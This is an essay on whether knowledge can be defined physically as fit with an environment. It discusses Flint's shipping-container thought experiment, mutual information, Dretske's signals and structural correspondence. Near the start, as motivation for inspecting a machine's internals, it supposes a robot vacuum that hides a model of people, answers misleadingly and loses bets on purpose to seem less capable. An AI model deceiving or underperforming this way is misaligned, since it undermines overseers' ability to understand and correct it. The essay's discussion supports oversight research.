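# Knowledge as fit with an environment, and whether it can be defined without goals

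## The question: can knowledge be described without an agent?

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, usually start with a person who believes something and ask what else must be true for the belief to count as knowledge. A smaller group of accounts starts with the person's surroundings and may leave out the person altogether. On these accounts, a thing has knowledge when it fits its environment, which means that it matches the environment or interacts with it successfully. Examples include an accurate map of a coast, a forecast that turns out right, and a bacterium that stays alive in its pond. Fit seems to be a physical relation that an observer could check with instruments. If it is, knowledge might be defined without mentioning a believer or a purpose.

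In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), Alex Flint imagines a closed shipping container with animals, plants and computers moving about inside. Someone points to one region of the container and claims that knowledge is accumulating there. Flint asks what this claim means at the level of physics and how anyone could test it. His second version replaces the container with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The tester doesn't know in advance how the supposed knowledge is encoded, where an agent ends and its environment begins, or which cells are computing.

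Flint has two reasons for starting at the physical level. One is that he hoped to use knowledge to explain agency. A ball rolls to the bottom of a hill, a computer converges on the square root of two, and a team of builders puts up a house. All three reach their end state despite some disturbance, but only the builders accumulate knowledge. Flint suggests that this may be the main difference between systems that contain an agent and systems that merely settle into an end state. An account of knowledge that took agents for granted couldn't explain agency, so he allows "agent" and "computer" in a definition only if it first defines them in physical terms.

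The other reason is practical. Flint works on AI alignment, the problem of building machines that use their abilities to good ends, and his example is a robot vacuum cleaner. Suppose the robot is building a model of human psychology, though nobody planned for it to do so. Its owner would want to know, and might well switch it off even if it hadn't yet acted on the model. Asking the robot would be unreliable, because a machine with a good model of people could give misleading answers. A commenter suggested watching what it would bet on, but Flint replied that it might lose money on purpose to look less clever than it is. The remaining option is to examine its insides. Flint would worry much less if he found only video footage of the household there, even though the footage might contain all the raw material for such a model. He wants to detect something that is both informative and ready for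 use in action, and he concedes that calling this "knowledge" may stretch the ordinary meaning of the word.

### The usual starting point

Most twentieth-century work on defining knowledge took a very different approach. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), the traditional analysis is that a subject S knows a proposition p exactly when p is true, S believes p, and S is justified in believing p. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed that these conditions aren't enough. In one of his two cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket, so he concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket.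 His belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge. Philosophers spent decades trying to repair the definition, but no analysis has won wide acceptance. Flint objects that everyone in this debate assumes a subject who has beliefs and argues only over what else knowledge requires, while someone looking into the shipping container hasn't yet identified a subject.

The complaint is fair about the form of the analysis but a little hard on some of the people who worked on it. Reliabilists, for instance, drop justification and require only that a reliable process produced the belief. Fred Dretske, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wanted an account on which a frog, a rat or his dog could know things without sophisticated reasoning, and he thought of reliable processes as conveying information. This goes partway towards describing knowledge in physical terms, but the reliabilist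 definition still contains the clause "S believes that p", and nobody has said which lumps of matter satisfy it.

Gettier's case also shows a risk in replacing belief with fit. Smith's belief matches the facts, but he doesn't have knowledge, so knowledge must require more than a match at one moment.

### Knowing how, standing for, aiming at

The traditional analysis concerns knowledge of facts, such as knowing that the tide turns at noon. Knowing how to do something, such as ride a bicycle, may be different. *Knowing How* (Cath, 2019) traces the traditional view of know-how to Gilbert Ryle's 1949 work and describes it as the view that know-how is not any kind of knowledge of facts, but is some kind of ability or complex disposition. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived the opposing view in 2001 and, according to *Knowing how to* (Navarro, 2021), set off the present debate. The dispute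 matters here because some versions of fit, such as a match between a record and the world, resemble knowledge of facts, while others, such as getting on well in an environment, resemble know-how. If know-how is just ability, even simple objects may have it, such as the screw that one reply to Flint credited with "knowing how" to fit a threaded hole.

Unlike a screw, a chart seems to stand for something else, in this case a coast. A representation is a state that stands for something else and can do so correctly or incorrectly. Its content is what it conveys about the world, for example that there is a reef two miles north of the harbour. If the reef is actually to the south, the content is false and the chart misrepresents the coast. To account for this, a theory of fit needs more than degrees of match. A chart with the reef in the wrong place matches the coast less well than a good chart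 does, but so does a blank sheet, which misrepresents nothing. To call the chart wrong, one must already have settled which coast it is about and what it conveys about that coast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* includes a version of this as the first of five separate problems about representation in science, namely what makes one thing a representation of another.

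A system is goal-directed, in the minimal sense, if it tends towards some outcome from varied starting conditions and despite disturbances. The builders are goal-directed in this sense because if rain stops work on Monday, they carry on on Tuesday. So is the ball on the hill, which reaches the bottom from many starting points and after many small knocks. Most people would say that the builders have a goal and the ball does not, but philosophers dispute what more is needed to have a goal. This is one good reason to define knowledge without goals, since a definition that relied on them would be subject to the same dispute.

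### Measuring a match in bits

The most precise notion of fit on offer comes from information theory. Take two things whose states vary, X and Y. The entropy of X, written H(X), measures in bits how uncertain its state is; when all the possible states are equally likely, it is the number of yes-or-no questions, each cutting the possibilities in half, that would pin the state down. H(X,Y) is the entropy of the two taken together. The mutual information between them is the amount by which the separate uncertainties exceed the joint one:

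I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

Suppose an object in the container is equally likely to be in any of eight places, numbered 1 to 8. Three yes-or-no questions will find it, so H(X) = 3 bits. A low-resolution camera records only whether the object is in 1 or 2, 3 or 4, 5 or 6, or 7 or 8. The record has four equally likely states, so H(Y) = 2 bits. The object's place determines the record, so the two together have only eight possible states, and H(X,Y) = 3 bits. The mutual information is 3 + 2 − 3 = 2 bits, which means that reading the record reduces the number of questions needed to find the object from three to one.

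The figure is the same in both directions. Reading the record removes 2 bits of uncertainty about the object, and someone who sees where the object is can work out the record, which removes the same amount of uncertainty about it. The formula doesn't distinguish the record from the thing recorded.

A single snapshot of the container doesn't have any mutual information in it either. The entropies depend on probabilities, so an observer would have to run the container many times, with the object in different places, and count how often each combination occurs. (Someone has to choose which runs to count, and it isn't obvious that physics settles that choice.) This measure excludes pure luck, because a mark made at random shares no information with the object, even if it happens to be in the right spot. But it doesn't exclude Smith's belief. Company presidents are mostly right about whom they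 will hire, and Smith can count coins, so over many runs beliefs formed in his way would share a good deal of information with the facts. Because mutual information is an average over runs, it would not pick out the one in which he was merely lucky.

### Fit for what?

Such a measure appeals to someone in Flint's position because it depends only on physical configurations and how often they occur together. An observer could in principle calculate it for a region of the container without decoding anything or first finding a subject. Flint was similarly drawn to the looser idea that knowledge is a capacity to get along harmoniously in a particular environment, because it might avoid the need to define goal-directedness.

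A problem appears when someone wants to use the record. If we replace the camera with one that confuses different places, so that its record gives 1 or 5, 2 or 6, 3 or 7, or 4 or 8, the mutual information is still exactly 2 bits. But a mechanical arm in the container that can sweep two neighbouring places in one movement gets the object every time when guided by the old record, and half the time when guided by the new one. The difference comes from the arm and what it is for, not from the amount of information in the record. We can define a goal predicate, meaning a condition that each situation either satisfies or fails, such as "the arm has the object after one movement". The old record is better relative to that predicate. But "the object has stayed where it was" is also a valid predicate, and the physics of the container gives no reason to choose one over the other.

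Chris Leong, a commenter on Flint's post, doubted that knowledge independent of goals would have a nice definition, because how much a given fact matters varies wildly with context and goal. Flint agreed that knowledge exists with respect to a goal. He then asked whether there is really no objective difference between an ordinary rock from space and an alien artifact inscribed with deep facts about the universe in a form that any intelligent species could decode.

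The concession doesn't settle the question. The artifact would help its finders with nearly any project, so it isn't tied to one purpose as the camera's record is tied to the arm. Simplicity doesn't seem to explain this broad usefulness. Notches on a piece of wood that track the moon over many nights are a very simple record, as Flint pointed out to another commenter, yet they give their owner far less to act on than a textbook of Newtonian mechanics. But "helps with nearly any project" still refers to projects. Perhaps one can average over goals without saying what a goal is, but someone would need to show that.

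### What an account has to do

A ship's chart and a rock on the beach are enough to fix what an account of knowledge as fit should achieve.

1. It should tell the chart from the rock. Light, wind and water have left traces of the coast on both, so the mere presence of traces can't be the difference.
2. It should allow for error. A chart with the reef in the wrong place is still a chart of that coast, and a bad one.
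3. It should explain why the chart is about the coast and the coast is not about the chart, although each matches the other equally well.
4. It should count knowledge that nobody ever uses. In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), Flint's example is an accurate chart that goes down with its ship, and the vacuum cleaner gives a less wistful reason, since its owner wants to know about the model before the machine acts on it.
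5. It should bring in no hidden goal. "Useful", "accessible", "relevant" and "successful" are the words to watch, because each of them is incomplete until someone adds what for.

It may not be possible to meet all of these requirements at once. The easiest way to tell the chart from the rock is that sailors steer by charts, but nobody ever steered by a chart that sank unread. We could say the sunken chart still contains knowledge because sailors *could* have steered by it, but then the rock might count too, since a patient physicist could recover a great deal from it. Excluding the rock because it takes too much work would depend on who is doing the work and what they want. The ban on hidden goals also makes error difficult to explain. A chart is wrong when it is not as it should be, and it is not clear how a purely physical relation could determine that.

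## Resemblance and shared information

A good chart looks like the coast it shows, so resemblance is a natural first guess at what makes the chart knowledge. Flint's first proposal is that knowledge accumulates in a region as the region comes to resemble the whole system more closely. Suppose someone opens the shipping container on two successive days and finds a sheet of paper whose marks match the positions of the crates more closely on the second day than on the first. It seems fair to say that knowledge has accumulated on the paper.

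An observer could measure this by dividing a map into small squares and comparing how dark each one is with how much light the matching patch of ground reflects. If dark squares tend to go with dark ground, the shade of a square helps to predict the shade of its patch, and vice versa. This is mutual information again, but the statistics come from the many patches of one map instead of many runs of the container, so a single snapshot is enough.

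The proposal fails when the map is in a computer's memory. A file may hold the coastline in finer detail than any paper map, yet nothing in the memory chip is shaped like a coast. The chip and the coast must be related somehow, since a screen can display the map, but an inspector wouldn't find the relation by comparing their shapes. If she decoded the file first, the match would depend heavily on her choice of decoder, and with enough freedom in that choice she could decode a gravel path into the coast of Norway. Any account based on mappings between structures therefore has to restrict which mappings count.

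### A computer and its casing

Flint's second proposal defines knowledge by mutual information instead of resemblance. Knowledge accumulates in a region when the mutual information between the region and the rest of the system rises. In his example, a computer with a camera scans the container for an object and writes the object's location to memory. Over many runs, the final state of the memory will vary with the location, whatever code the computer uses, so knowledge can be stored as zeros and ones under this definition.

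The light that reaches the camera also reaches the computer's casing. Each photon may excite an electron or break a chemical bond, and the pattern of these changes depends on where the object stood. A precise enough instrument may be able to recover as much information about the object from the casing as from the computer's memory. Flint gives a larger example, in which a rock orbiting the Earth collects traces of human affairs from light reflected off the planet, though few people would say that the rock is learning history.

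Self-knowledge is a problem as well. Imagine a computer that examines its own processor with an electron microscope and draws up a circuit diagram. It is plainly learning something. But if X is the whole computer, and we ask how much information X shares with itself, the formula gives

I(X;X) = H(X) + H(X) − H(X,X) = H(X)

because taking a thing together with itself adds no uncertainty. Say the processor could have any of sixteen layouts, all equally likely, and the memory starts blank. The computer's entropy is 4 bits. After the scan the memory holds a copy of the layout, which adds no uncertainty either, so the entropy is still 4 bits and the measure hasn't moved. A rock also shares all of its entropy with itself, which makes it a perfect map of itself.

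One commenter suggested looking for a part of the computer that accumulates knowledge about the whole. This works in the example, since the information shared between memory and processor rises from 0 to 4 bits. But someone has to decide which part of the computer holds the knowledge and which part the knowledge is about, and Flint's tester isn't supposed to have that division in advance. If she tried every possible division, she would also find neighbouring patches of casing that share information because the same light struck both.

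### Getting rid of the casing

Several of Flint's readers thought that mutual information could still define knowledge despite the example of the casing. One expected the problem to disappear with less precise measurement, since the traces in the casing are so slight. Another pointed out that a ship a couple of atoms further to the left would still make the same map of the coastline, whereas a moon rock shifted by as little would not end up with the same information about human history. These replies are partly right, but somebody must choose an instrument that misses broken bonds and still detects the charge in a memory cell, and a slightly less sensitive one would miss both. Some accidental traces are also large. Wallpaper behind a picture keeps its colour while the rest fades, leaving a dark rectangle that shows where the picture hung. No reasonable loss of precision will remove the rectangle,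 yet if the casing contains no knowledge, the wall presumably contains none either.

A different reply compares the casing with a coded message. In a one-time pad, the sender combines each message bit A with a random bit B to get a coded bit C, which is 1 if A and B differ and 0 if they match. If B is a fair coin toss, C shares no information with A, although anyone who knows B can recover A exactly from C. Heat, stray light and old scratches might act like B for the casing. The imprints would then be noise to an observer who is uncertain about these factors.

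This reply works only if the noise completely obscures the mark at every spot or reverses all the marks together. Suppose the object is in either the left or the right half of the container and leaves a mark showing which at each of a thousand spots on the casing, and suppose noise reverses 40 per cent of the marks. A single spot then carries only about 0.03 bits. But if the reversals are independent, a majority vote over all thousand spots will almost always give the right answer, and a real casing has far more than a thousand spots. Its author also accepted that an observer who better understood the other influences would count the traces as knowledge, as we do with photographic film, so whether the casing contains knowledge would depend on the observer.

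The one-time pad also makes it hard to say where the knowledge is. If a computer encrypts its map of the coast with a random key and keeps the key in another room, the encrypted file alone shares no information with the coast, but the file and the key together share as much as the original map did.

The commenter duck_master, replying to Flint, accepted the awkward result and argued that the rock really does know about human affairs, at least as a quantum object. As an ordinary lump, it would know only roughly what it is made of and where its largest cracks are. Another commenter, TAG, asked how knowledge could ever be absent on this view, and duck_master answered that knowledge of a particular fact could be. The position is consistent, but it implies that even the carpet knows a good deal about the household, so it doesn't help the owner of the robot vacuum cleaner distinguish a machine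 with a theory of human psychology from a machine with some videos.

### Digital layers and the data recorder

In *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers* (2021), Flint tries to exclude the casing by restricting which physical differences count. A digital abstraction layer is a way of grouping a system's detailed physical states so that knowing the present group is enough to predict the next one. The electrons in a memory cell can take up many arrangements, but engineers sort these into "high" and "low". Someone who knows which cells are high can work out the computer's next step without tracking the electrons. Most groupings don't allow this kind of prediction. In the Game of Life, for example, knowing whether each row has an odd or even number of live cells isn't enough to predict whether it will have an odd or even number at the next step.

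Flint's third proposal defines knowledge as the mutual information between the high-level states of such a layer in some region and the low-level state of the whole system. He meant this to include computers, brains and genomes and to exclude traces like those in the casing, but it isn't clear that it excludes the traces. If a broken bond stays broken, then "broken" and "intact" are groups with the required property, at least while the lights are off, because whichever holds now will hold at the next moment. The rectangle on the wallpaper meets the definition even more easily. A computer's high-level states do more than stay the same, but the definition doesn't require them to.

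A commenter found a fault in the mathematics as well. Call the low-level state X and the high-level state Y. Since Y is only a grouping of X, anyone who knows X knows Y, and H(X,Y) is simply H(X). So

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X) = H(Y)

and the high-level state shares with the low-level state exactly its own entropy. Taking the low-level state of the whole system makes no difference, because the whole system includes the region. The measure therefore reflects how varied the high-level states are and nothing about what they have to do with the world. A computer that filled its memory with random digits would get the highest possible score. Flint conceded the point. He had thought that abstraction layers took care of self-knowledge, and they don't. We can avoid the collapse by comparing the region only with its surroundings, but then a computer's knowledge of itself drops out again.

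Even with that repair, the data recorder is still a problem for this measure. Suppose one machine stores every image from its camera, while another uses the same images to build a model of its surroundings and then deletes them. The recorder shares at least as much information with the surroundings as the modeller does, because a calculation from the images can't add information about the surroundings that the images lacked. By this measure, replacing a recording with a model never increases knowledge and often reduces it, which Flint finds strange.

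Arithmetic provides a purer case. duck_master didn't know what 384,384 × 20,201 was, typed it into a calculator and found that it was 7,764,941,184. The question already determined the answer, so the calculation added no shared information. The recorder and the sum are stronger objections than the casing because they hold whatever instrument or prior we choose. If knowledge can grow while shared information stays the same or shrinks, knowledge can't be an amount of shared information.

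### Information within reach

Perhaps only information that someone can extract with reasonable effort should count. Chloe Thompson, another of Flint's commenters, tried to capture this with the lengths of computer programs. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x, and K(x|r) the length of the shortest one that does so when it can also read r. Then r's knowledge of x is K(x) − K(x|r), the amount by which reading r shortens the program. This applies to single objects, so nobody needs to run the container repeatedly or know how an inscription came about. If someone puts a dot on a map at random and it lands in the right place, the map now contains knowledge, which Thompson thought was an advantage, though Gettier would have disagreed. She soon noticed that a short program may take centuries to run, for example if it tries every possible key to a code, and her measure counts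 only length. Its average is also close to ordinary mutual information.

Another suggestion was to count the yes-or-no questions about a subject that a newcomer could answer from a region within some limit on effort. Flint liked this and tried it on chemistry. A newcomer could in principle answer more questions from a laboratory than from the raw data of its experiments, more from the data than from the journal papers, and more from the papers than from the textbook. But answers take the most effort to get from the laboratory and the least from the textbook. The textbook may therefore score highest when the limit is low, but with a high enough limit the laboratory, and perhaps even a rock, would score higher than the textbook. Flint saw that the questions also need to be weighted. A newcomer could find out from the laboratory what a particular flask weighs, but someone pursuing a goal is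 more likely to ask how to make a certain molecule.

Two files can share the same amount of information with an object's location but help answer different questions about it. Take an object that is equally likely to be in any of eight places, and number the places in order with three binary digits, from 000 to 111. One file stores these digits as they are. A second file stores whether the first two digits differ, whether the last two differ, and the last digit. Each file determines the place exactly, so each shares 3 bits with it. Suppose the reader can look at only one digit of a file. The first digit of the first file tells her whether the object is in the first four places or the last four, but no single digit of the second file helps her answer that question. If she instead wants to know whether the object is in the middle four places or the outer four, she can read the first digit of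 the second file, while no single digit of the first file helps.

Rewriting one file as the other requires no new observation, so calculation can increase the usable information about a given question. The data recorder example needs a measure that allows for this. Xu and colleagues (2020) develop a general measure of this kind in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, where the amount of information depends on which decoders are permitted.

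In one sense we can do this without a user. "Every circuit with fewer than a thousand gates" describes a set of decoders in physical terms, without mentioning a person or a purpose. But we still have to explain why that set matters and a larger one doesn't, and we still need to choose a question. Averaging over questions, as we might average over goals for the alien artifact, doesn't avoid that choice if every question counts equally. The two files tie when we average over all possible yes-or-no questions about the place, and so does any other scrambled version, because scrambling a file only changes which questions are easy. To prefer the textbook to an encrypted textbook, we must give some questions more weight than others. Perhaps physics supplies a natural weighting, but nobody in the exchange with Flint produced one.

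### Dretske's signals

Forty years earlier Fred Dretske had built a theory of knowledge on the same branch of mathematics in his book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). He was less interested in how much information a signal carries than in what it carries. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, points out that nobody can average the news that his grandmother had a stroke with the news that his daughter is getting married. His definition therefore applies to individual signals:

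A signal r carries the information that s is F when the probability that s is F is 1 given r and k, but less than 1 given k alone.

Here k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is some fuel left if the probability that there is some, given the reading, is 1. The connection must be lawful. A thermometer in one room carries no information about the room next door, even if the two rooms happen to be at the same temperature, because its reading would have been the same if the other room had been colder.

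Requiring a probability of 1 is demanding, but Dretske gives three reasons for it. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that an animal is a dog and the information that it is female without carrying the information that it is a female dog, because the first two could each have a probability of 0.91 while the combination fell below 0.9. Second, Dretske holds that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. He calls this the xerox principle, and two links at 0.91 could break it, because the probability of A given C could fall below 0.9. Third, someone who draws a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones without looking at it doesn't know that it is red, and a somewhat higher proportion of red balls wouldn't change that.

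In *Probability and information*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes made the requirement of probability 1 his central objection to Dretske's book, though he did not think the mistake was fatal to Dretske's general plan. One worry is that no real instrument reaches 1, since springs weaken and wires corrode. Dretske replies that we calculate the probabilities with certain background conditions held fixed, just as we call a room empty despite the dust and air in it. He admits that the choice of conditions is somewhat arbitrary or pragmatic, but finds the same element in our ordinary notion of knowledge. That may be a good defence of his analysis of the ordinary notion, but it is more of a problem for someone who wants knowledge to be a plain physical relation, because "pragmatic" usually means that the choice depends on somebody's purposes.

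An example in Dretske's later essay *Epistemology and Information* shows how much the choice can matter. Eight employees draw lots for an unpleasant task and send their employer a memo with the name of the person chosen. The draw generates 3 bits. But Barbara is in poor health, so they have agreed to write "Herman" if the lot falls on her. A quarter of the memos will therefore say "Herman" and leave two candidates, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, so the memos carry 3 − 0.25 = 2.75 bits on average. If the memo says "Nancy", Nancy must have been chosen, but it is less clear that the employer knows this, since he would have trusted a memo saying "Herman" just as readily. On Dretske's 1981 account, which judged each signal separately, he does know. In the later essay Dretske leaves the matter open and says that we can express the choice in communication theory but can't use the theory to settle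 it. Flint's observer faces a similar choice when she decides which runs of the container to count.

On Dretske's account, knowledge is belief caused or sustained by the corresponding information. Suppose a friend has arranged to announce himself with three quick knocks, a pause and three more. You know he has arrived if that pattern makes you believe it, but not if any knock at all would have convinced you, because then the pattern that carried the information played no part in producing the belief. The account also explains why Smith lacks knowledge in the ten coins case. He reasoned from the claim that Jones would get the job, and since Jones wasn't going to get it, nothing the company president said could have carried that information.

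The casing is no longer a problem, because it may carry information about the object but has no beliefs. The data recorder has none either, because it keeps everything it receives, which counted in its favour when we were counting bits. Dretske observes that a photograph of a cup with coffee in it also shows roughly how much coffee there is and what shape the cup is. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" gives only the one fact. To recognise something, a system has to move from coding like the photograph's to coding like the sentence's, and so discard information. On Dretske's view, a computer that merely passed on everything it received would recognise nothing, because it wouldn't be responding to what different inputs have in common.

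### The child and the airplane

The content of a belief can't simply be the information it carries at the time, because a belief can be false, while information in Dretske's sense must be true. If a tank is empty, nothing carries the information that there is fuel in it, whatever the fuel gauge shows.

Dretske compares a false belief to an error on a map. A patch of blue ink means that there is water at a certain spot, even when the mapmaker has made a mistake, because the ink's function is to carry that information. Nobody assigns functions to neurons, but he thinks that learning has a similar effect. A teacher shows a child birds and other things and corrects her mistakes until some structure in her head responds to the information that a thing is a bird. Later she sees an airplane and says "bird". She misrepresents the airplane as a bird because it has triggered a structure that developed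 to carry information about birds.

Critics of Dretske's account focus on the learning period, which is its weak point. If an airplane had passed overhead during the lessons, the child would presumably have called it a bird then too. So even at that stage, her response depended on there being a bird or something that looked enough like one, and the probability of a bird given the response was less than 1. If the structure developed to carry the information "bird or distant airplane", what she says later is true rather than mistaken. It doesn't help that no airplane happened to pass, because Dretske insists that information depends on lawful connections, not coincidences. He could treat the absence of airplanes as one of his fixed background conditions, but he would have to explain why it stops being fixed when the lessons end.

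Dretske's solution to a related puzzle makes this problem worse. The puzzle is why a child taught with samples of water doesn't acquire the concept of oxygen instead, since every sample also contains oxygen. His answer is that she won't respond in the same way to rust or air, which contain oxygen too. That seems right, but if we test the other child the same way, with an airplane in place of the rust, we find that her concept covers airplanes.

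A defender's best reply is probably that the teacher would have corrected the child. But then the teacher's idea of a bird, and the teacher's wish that the child share it, determine what the child's belief is about, so this explanation of error depends on someone with a goal. In "Misrepresentation" (1986), Dretske turned to functions, meaning what a part is supposed to do. A structure with the function of indicating birds can fail when an airplane goes by, and we don't need to say when the lessons ended to explain the error. The blue ink also had a function, but only because mapmakers gave it one.

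### What a region must share

Information might still be necessary for knowledge even if it isn't enough. Flint and Dretske both think so, and they seem to be right about charts and fuel gauges. If the marks on a sheet of paper would have been the same whatever the coast was like, the paper contains no knowledge of the coast.

The condition doesn't extend to everything we know. The cube root of 27 could not have been anything other than 3, so that fact generates no information, and in Dretske's words, "Mathematical knowledge appears to be cheap indeed." In the 1981 book he limited his theory to facts that could have been otherwise. An observer of the shipping container would have to limit it further, to facts that vary between runs. The laws of motion are the same in every run, so their entropy across the runs is zero, and a textbook of Newtonian mechanics in the corner shares no information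 with them. Likewise, a vacuum cleaner built with an excellent theory of people would share no information with the facts of human psychology that hold in every household. To detect the theory by measuring shared information, an observer would need runs in which people worked differently, and she would have to decide which differences to include.

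## Structural correspondence

A textbook of mechanics may share no information with the laws of motion, but a clockwork model of the planets can still move as the planets do. An observer could check this by comparing one model with one solar system, without repeated runs. Perhaps a thing fits its surroundings when its parts are related to one another as the parts of the surroundings are. This definition would also cover the chart in a computer's memory, since two things can share a pattern of relations without looking alike.

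Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, makes the idea exact. Take some dots on a chart, v₁, v₂ and so on, and some harbours, x₁, x₂ and so on. Let V be a relation among the dots and H a relation among the harbours. There is a structural correspondence between V and H if some function f assigns a harbour to every dot, leaves out no harbour, and meets this condition for every pair of dots:

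V(vᵢ, vⱼ) if and only if H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

On a chart with a scale of one centimetre to the kilometre, V could be "less than 5 centimetres from" and H "less than 5 kilometres from". Two dots are then less than 5 centimetres apart exactly when their harbours are less than 5 kilometres apart. The definition allows a harbour to have two dots. If each harbour has only one, the function also works in reverse, so the correspondence holds in both directions.

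### Reasoning with a stand-in

A sailor who wants to know which of two harbours is nearer can measure the chart instead of sailing to both. Swoyer, in *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning* (1991), argues that shared structure is important because it lets us reason about a representation and draw conclusions about the thing it represents. The relations needn't be spatial. Shea mentions a mnemonic for the first eight American presidents, "Will a jolly man make a jolly visitor?" The order of the words matches the order of the presidents, so anyone who remembers the sentence can work out that Van Buren came straight after Jackson.

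Robert Cummins devised a case in which a small driverless car has to get through a walled maze without anyone doing any reasoning. As the car rolls forward, cog wheels on its rear axle pull a card through it, and a pin rides in a slot that runs along the card. Where the slot bends right, the pin steers the wheels right. If the bends in the slot match the bends in the track, and the car starts in the right place, it reaches the end without hitting the sides. The car never detects where it is. The pin's position on the card continues to match the car's position on the track only because the same wheels move both. Shea points out that if the car kept detecting its location, it would no longer be relying on the correspondence.

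Correspondence can be useful even without shared information. In an example Shea takes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, an ant crawling over sand traces, by chance, a figure that looks like Winston Churchill. The figure carries no information about Churchill, but someone who noticed the likeness could measure the figure to compare the distance between Churchill's eyes with the length of his nose.

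### Pebbles and cities

Correspondences of this kind are far too easy to find. Take three pebbles, a, b and c, and assign them to Oslo, Paris and Rome in that order. "Is north of" holds between Oslo and Paris, Paris and Rome, and Oslo and Rome. A matching relation among the pebbles must hold between a and b, b and c, and a and c, and between no other pairs. In logic, any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation, so those three pairs are such a relation. The pebbles therefore mirror the order of the cities from north to south.

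The pebbles mirror every other relation among the cities too. Within their city limits, Rome has more people than Paris and Paris has more than Oslo, so for population we pick the pairs (c, b), (b, a) and (c, a). Three things form nine ordered pairs, counting each thing paired with itself, and any set of these pairs counts as a two-place relation. There are therefore 2⁹ = 512 such relations among the cities and 512 among the pebbles, and our assignment matches each relation among the cities to one among the pebbles. If we swapped the pebbles round, every relation would still have a match.

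Bertrand Russell argued that all we can know about the external world is its structure. The mathematician Max Newman objected in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that someone who knows only that the world has a certain structure knows little more than how many things it contains. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* (Lutz, 2017) distinguishes two readings of this argument. On the first, we claim only that *some* relations have the structure, and our knowledge does shrink to little more than the number of things. On the second, we know how the relations that actually hold among things are arranged, which is knowing a good deal even if we don't know which things they are.

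So a theory of fit has to specify which relations count. *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* argues that Russell could have escaped the objection by relying on his view that we perceive some relations. Contessa, in *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning*, starts from a user who interprets one thing in terms of another and can then draw inferences from the first to the second. Both suggestions are reasonable for people with charts, but they presuppose a perceiver or a user, and Flint's observer has not yet found one. We might instead count only natural relations, such as distance and weight, on both sides. Shea thinks this would exclude too much, and that we would still need a principled reason for counting some relations and not others.

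### A rock that runs a program

Putnam argued in 1988 that a process is no harder to match than a handful of pebbles. He was arguing against the theory that having a mind is a matter of running the right program. He claimed that every ordinary object runs every finite automaton, a simple kind of program that consists of a list of states and a rule for which state comes next. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's argument for an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B.

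Radiation from outside keeps changing a rock slightly, so between 12:00 and 12:07 it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Suppose s₁ stands for the states it passes through in the first minute, s₂ for those in the second, and so on up to s₇. If a is defined as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and b as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, as the automaton requires. The same method works for any other automaton that takes no input. According to Oron Shagrir, John Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him and the word processor WordStar.

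Chalmers replies that an automaton's rule covers what *would* happen as well as what does. If the system were in state a, it would have to go on to b, however it had got into a. The rock fails this test because, if a cloud had crossed the sun at 12:03, it might have ended up in a state other than a or b. An automaton may also have rules for states that never occur in a particular run, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those. Putnam has therefore matched the rock only to a trace, the record of one run. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended the weaker claim that every open system implements such a trace over a limited time, which Chalmers's reply does not refute.

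Chalmers then finds that his own requirement isn't strict enough. Suppose an object contains a clock (a part that reliably ticks through a series of states) and a dial (a part that stays wherever someone sets it). Take an automaton in which A and B lead to each other, and so do C and D. We can define A as "dial at 1, odd tick", B as "dial at 1, even tick", C as "dial at 2, odd tick" and D as "dial at 2, even tick". Whichever state the object is in, the right one will follow. A mark on a rock can serve as a dial, and most physical systems probably contain something that serves as a clock, so the original result holds almost as widely as before.

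Chalmers's remedy is to consider richer automata. When an automaton takes inputs, one state can lead to several others, which a clock that ticks on regardless can't imitate. But a machine that always prints zero, with a dial and a record of its inputs added, would still count as running a program that tests numbers for primality and then prints zero whatever the answer. Chalmers therefore divides each state of the automaton into several parts, assigns each part to a separate physical region, and requires the regions to influence one another as the parts do. Very few objects meet this condition for a complicated automaton.

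This is progress for anyone who wants to define fit physically, because an observer can test such a condition by disturbing one region and watching the others. But lawful correspondence is too common to be knowledge. A cup of tea loses roughly the same fraction of its remaining excess heat every minute, and a capacitor discharging through a resistor loses its charge in the same way. With the right resistor, the heat and the charge fall at the same proportional rate, and a larger initial charge corresponds to hotter tea. An engineer could use the circuit to predict when the tea will be cool enough to drink, but an identical circuit that nobody is using has no knowledge of tea, even though it corresponds to the tea just as well.

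### Relations that the system uses

Artiga (2026) notes that defenders of mental representation appeal to structural representations when critics accuse their theories of letting in too much. They can hardly do so if pebbles and capacitors get in as well. Shea's solution is to count only what he calls exploitable correspondences. A correspondence between V and H is exploitable for a system if

1. the system's processing is systematically sensitive to V, and
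2. H and the things it relates are of significance to the system.

Vervet monkeys' alarm calls illustrate what the first condition excludes. The monkeys have different calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards than snakes, so by Newman's method we can define a relation among the three calls that mirrors "is higher than". But a monkey responds to the eagle call without comparing it with the other two, so the relation among the calls doesn't affect what it does. The relation must also exist apart from the system's reactions. Otherwise, we could call two symbols related simply because a machine reacts to them in similar ways, and arbitrary relations would count again.

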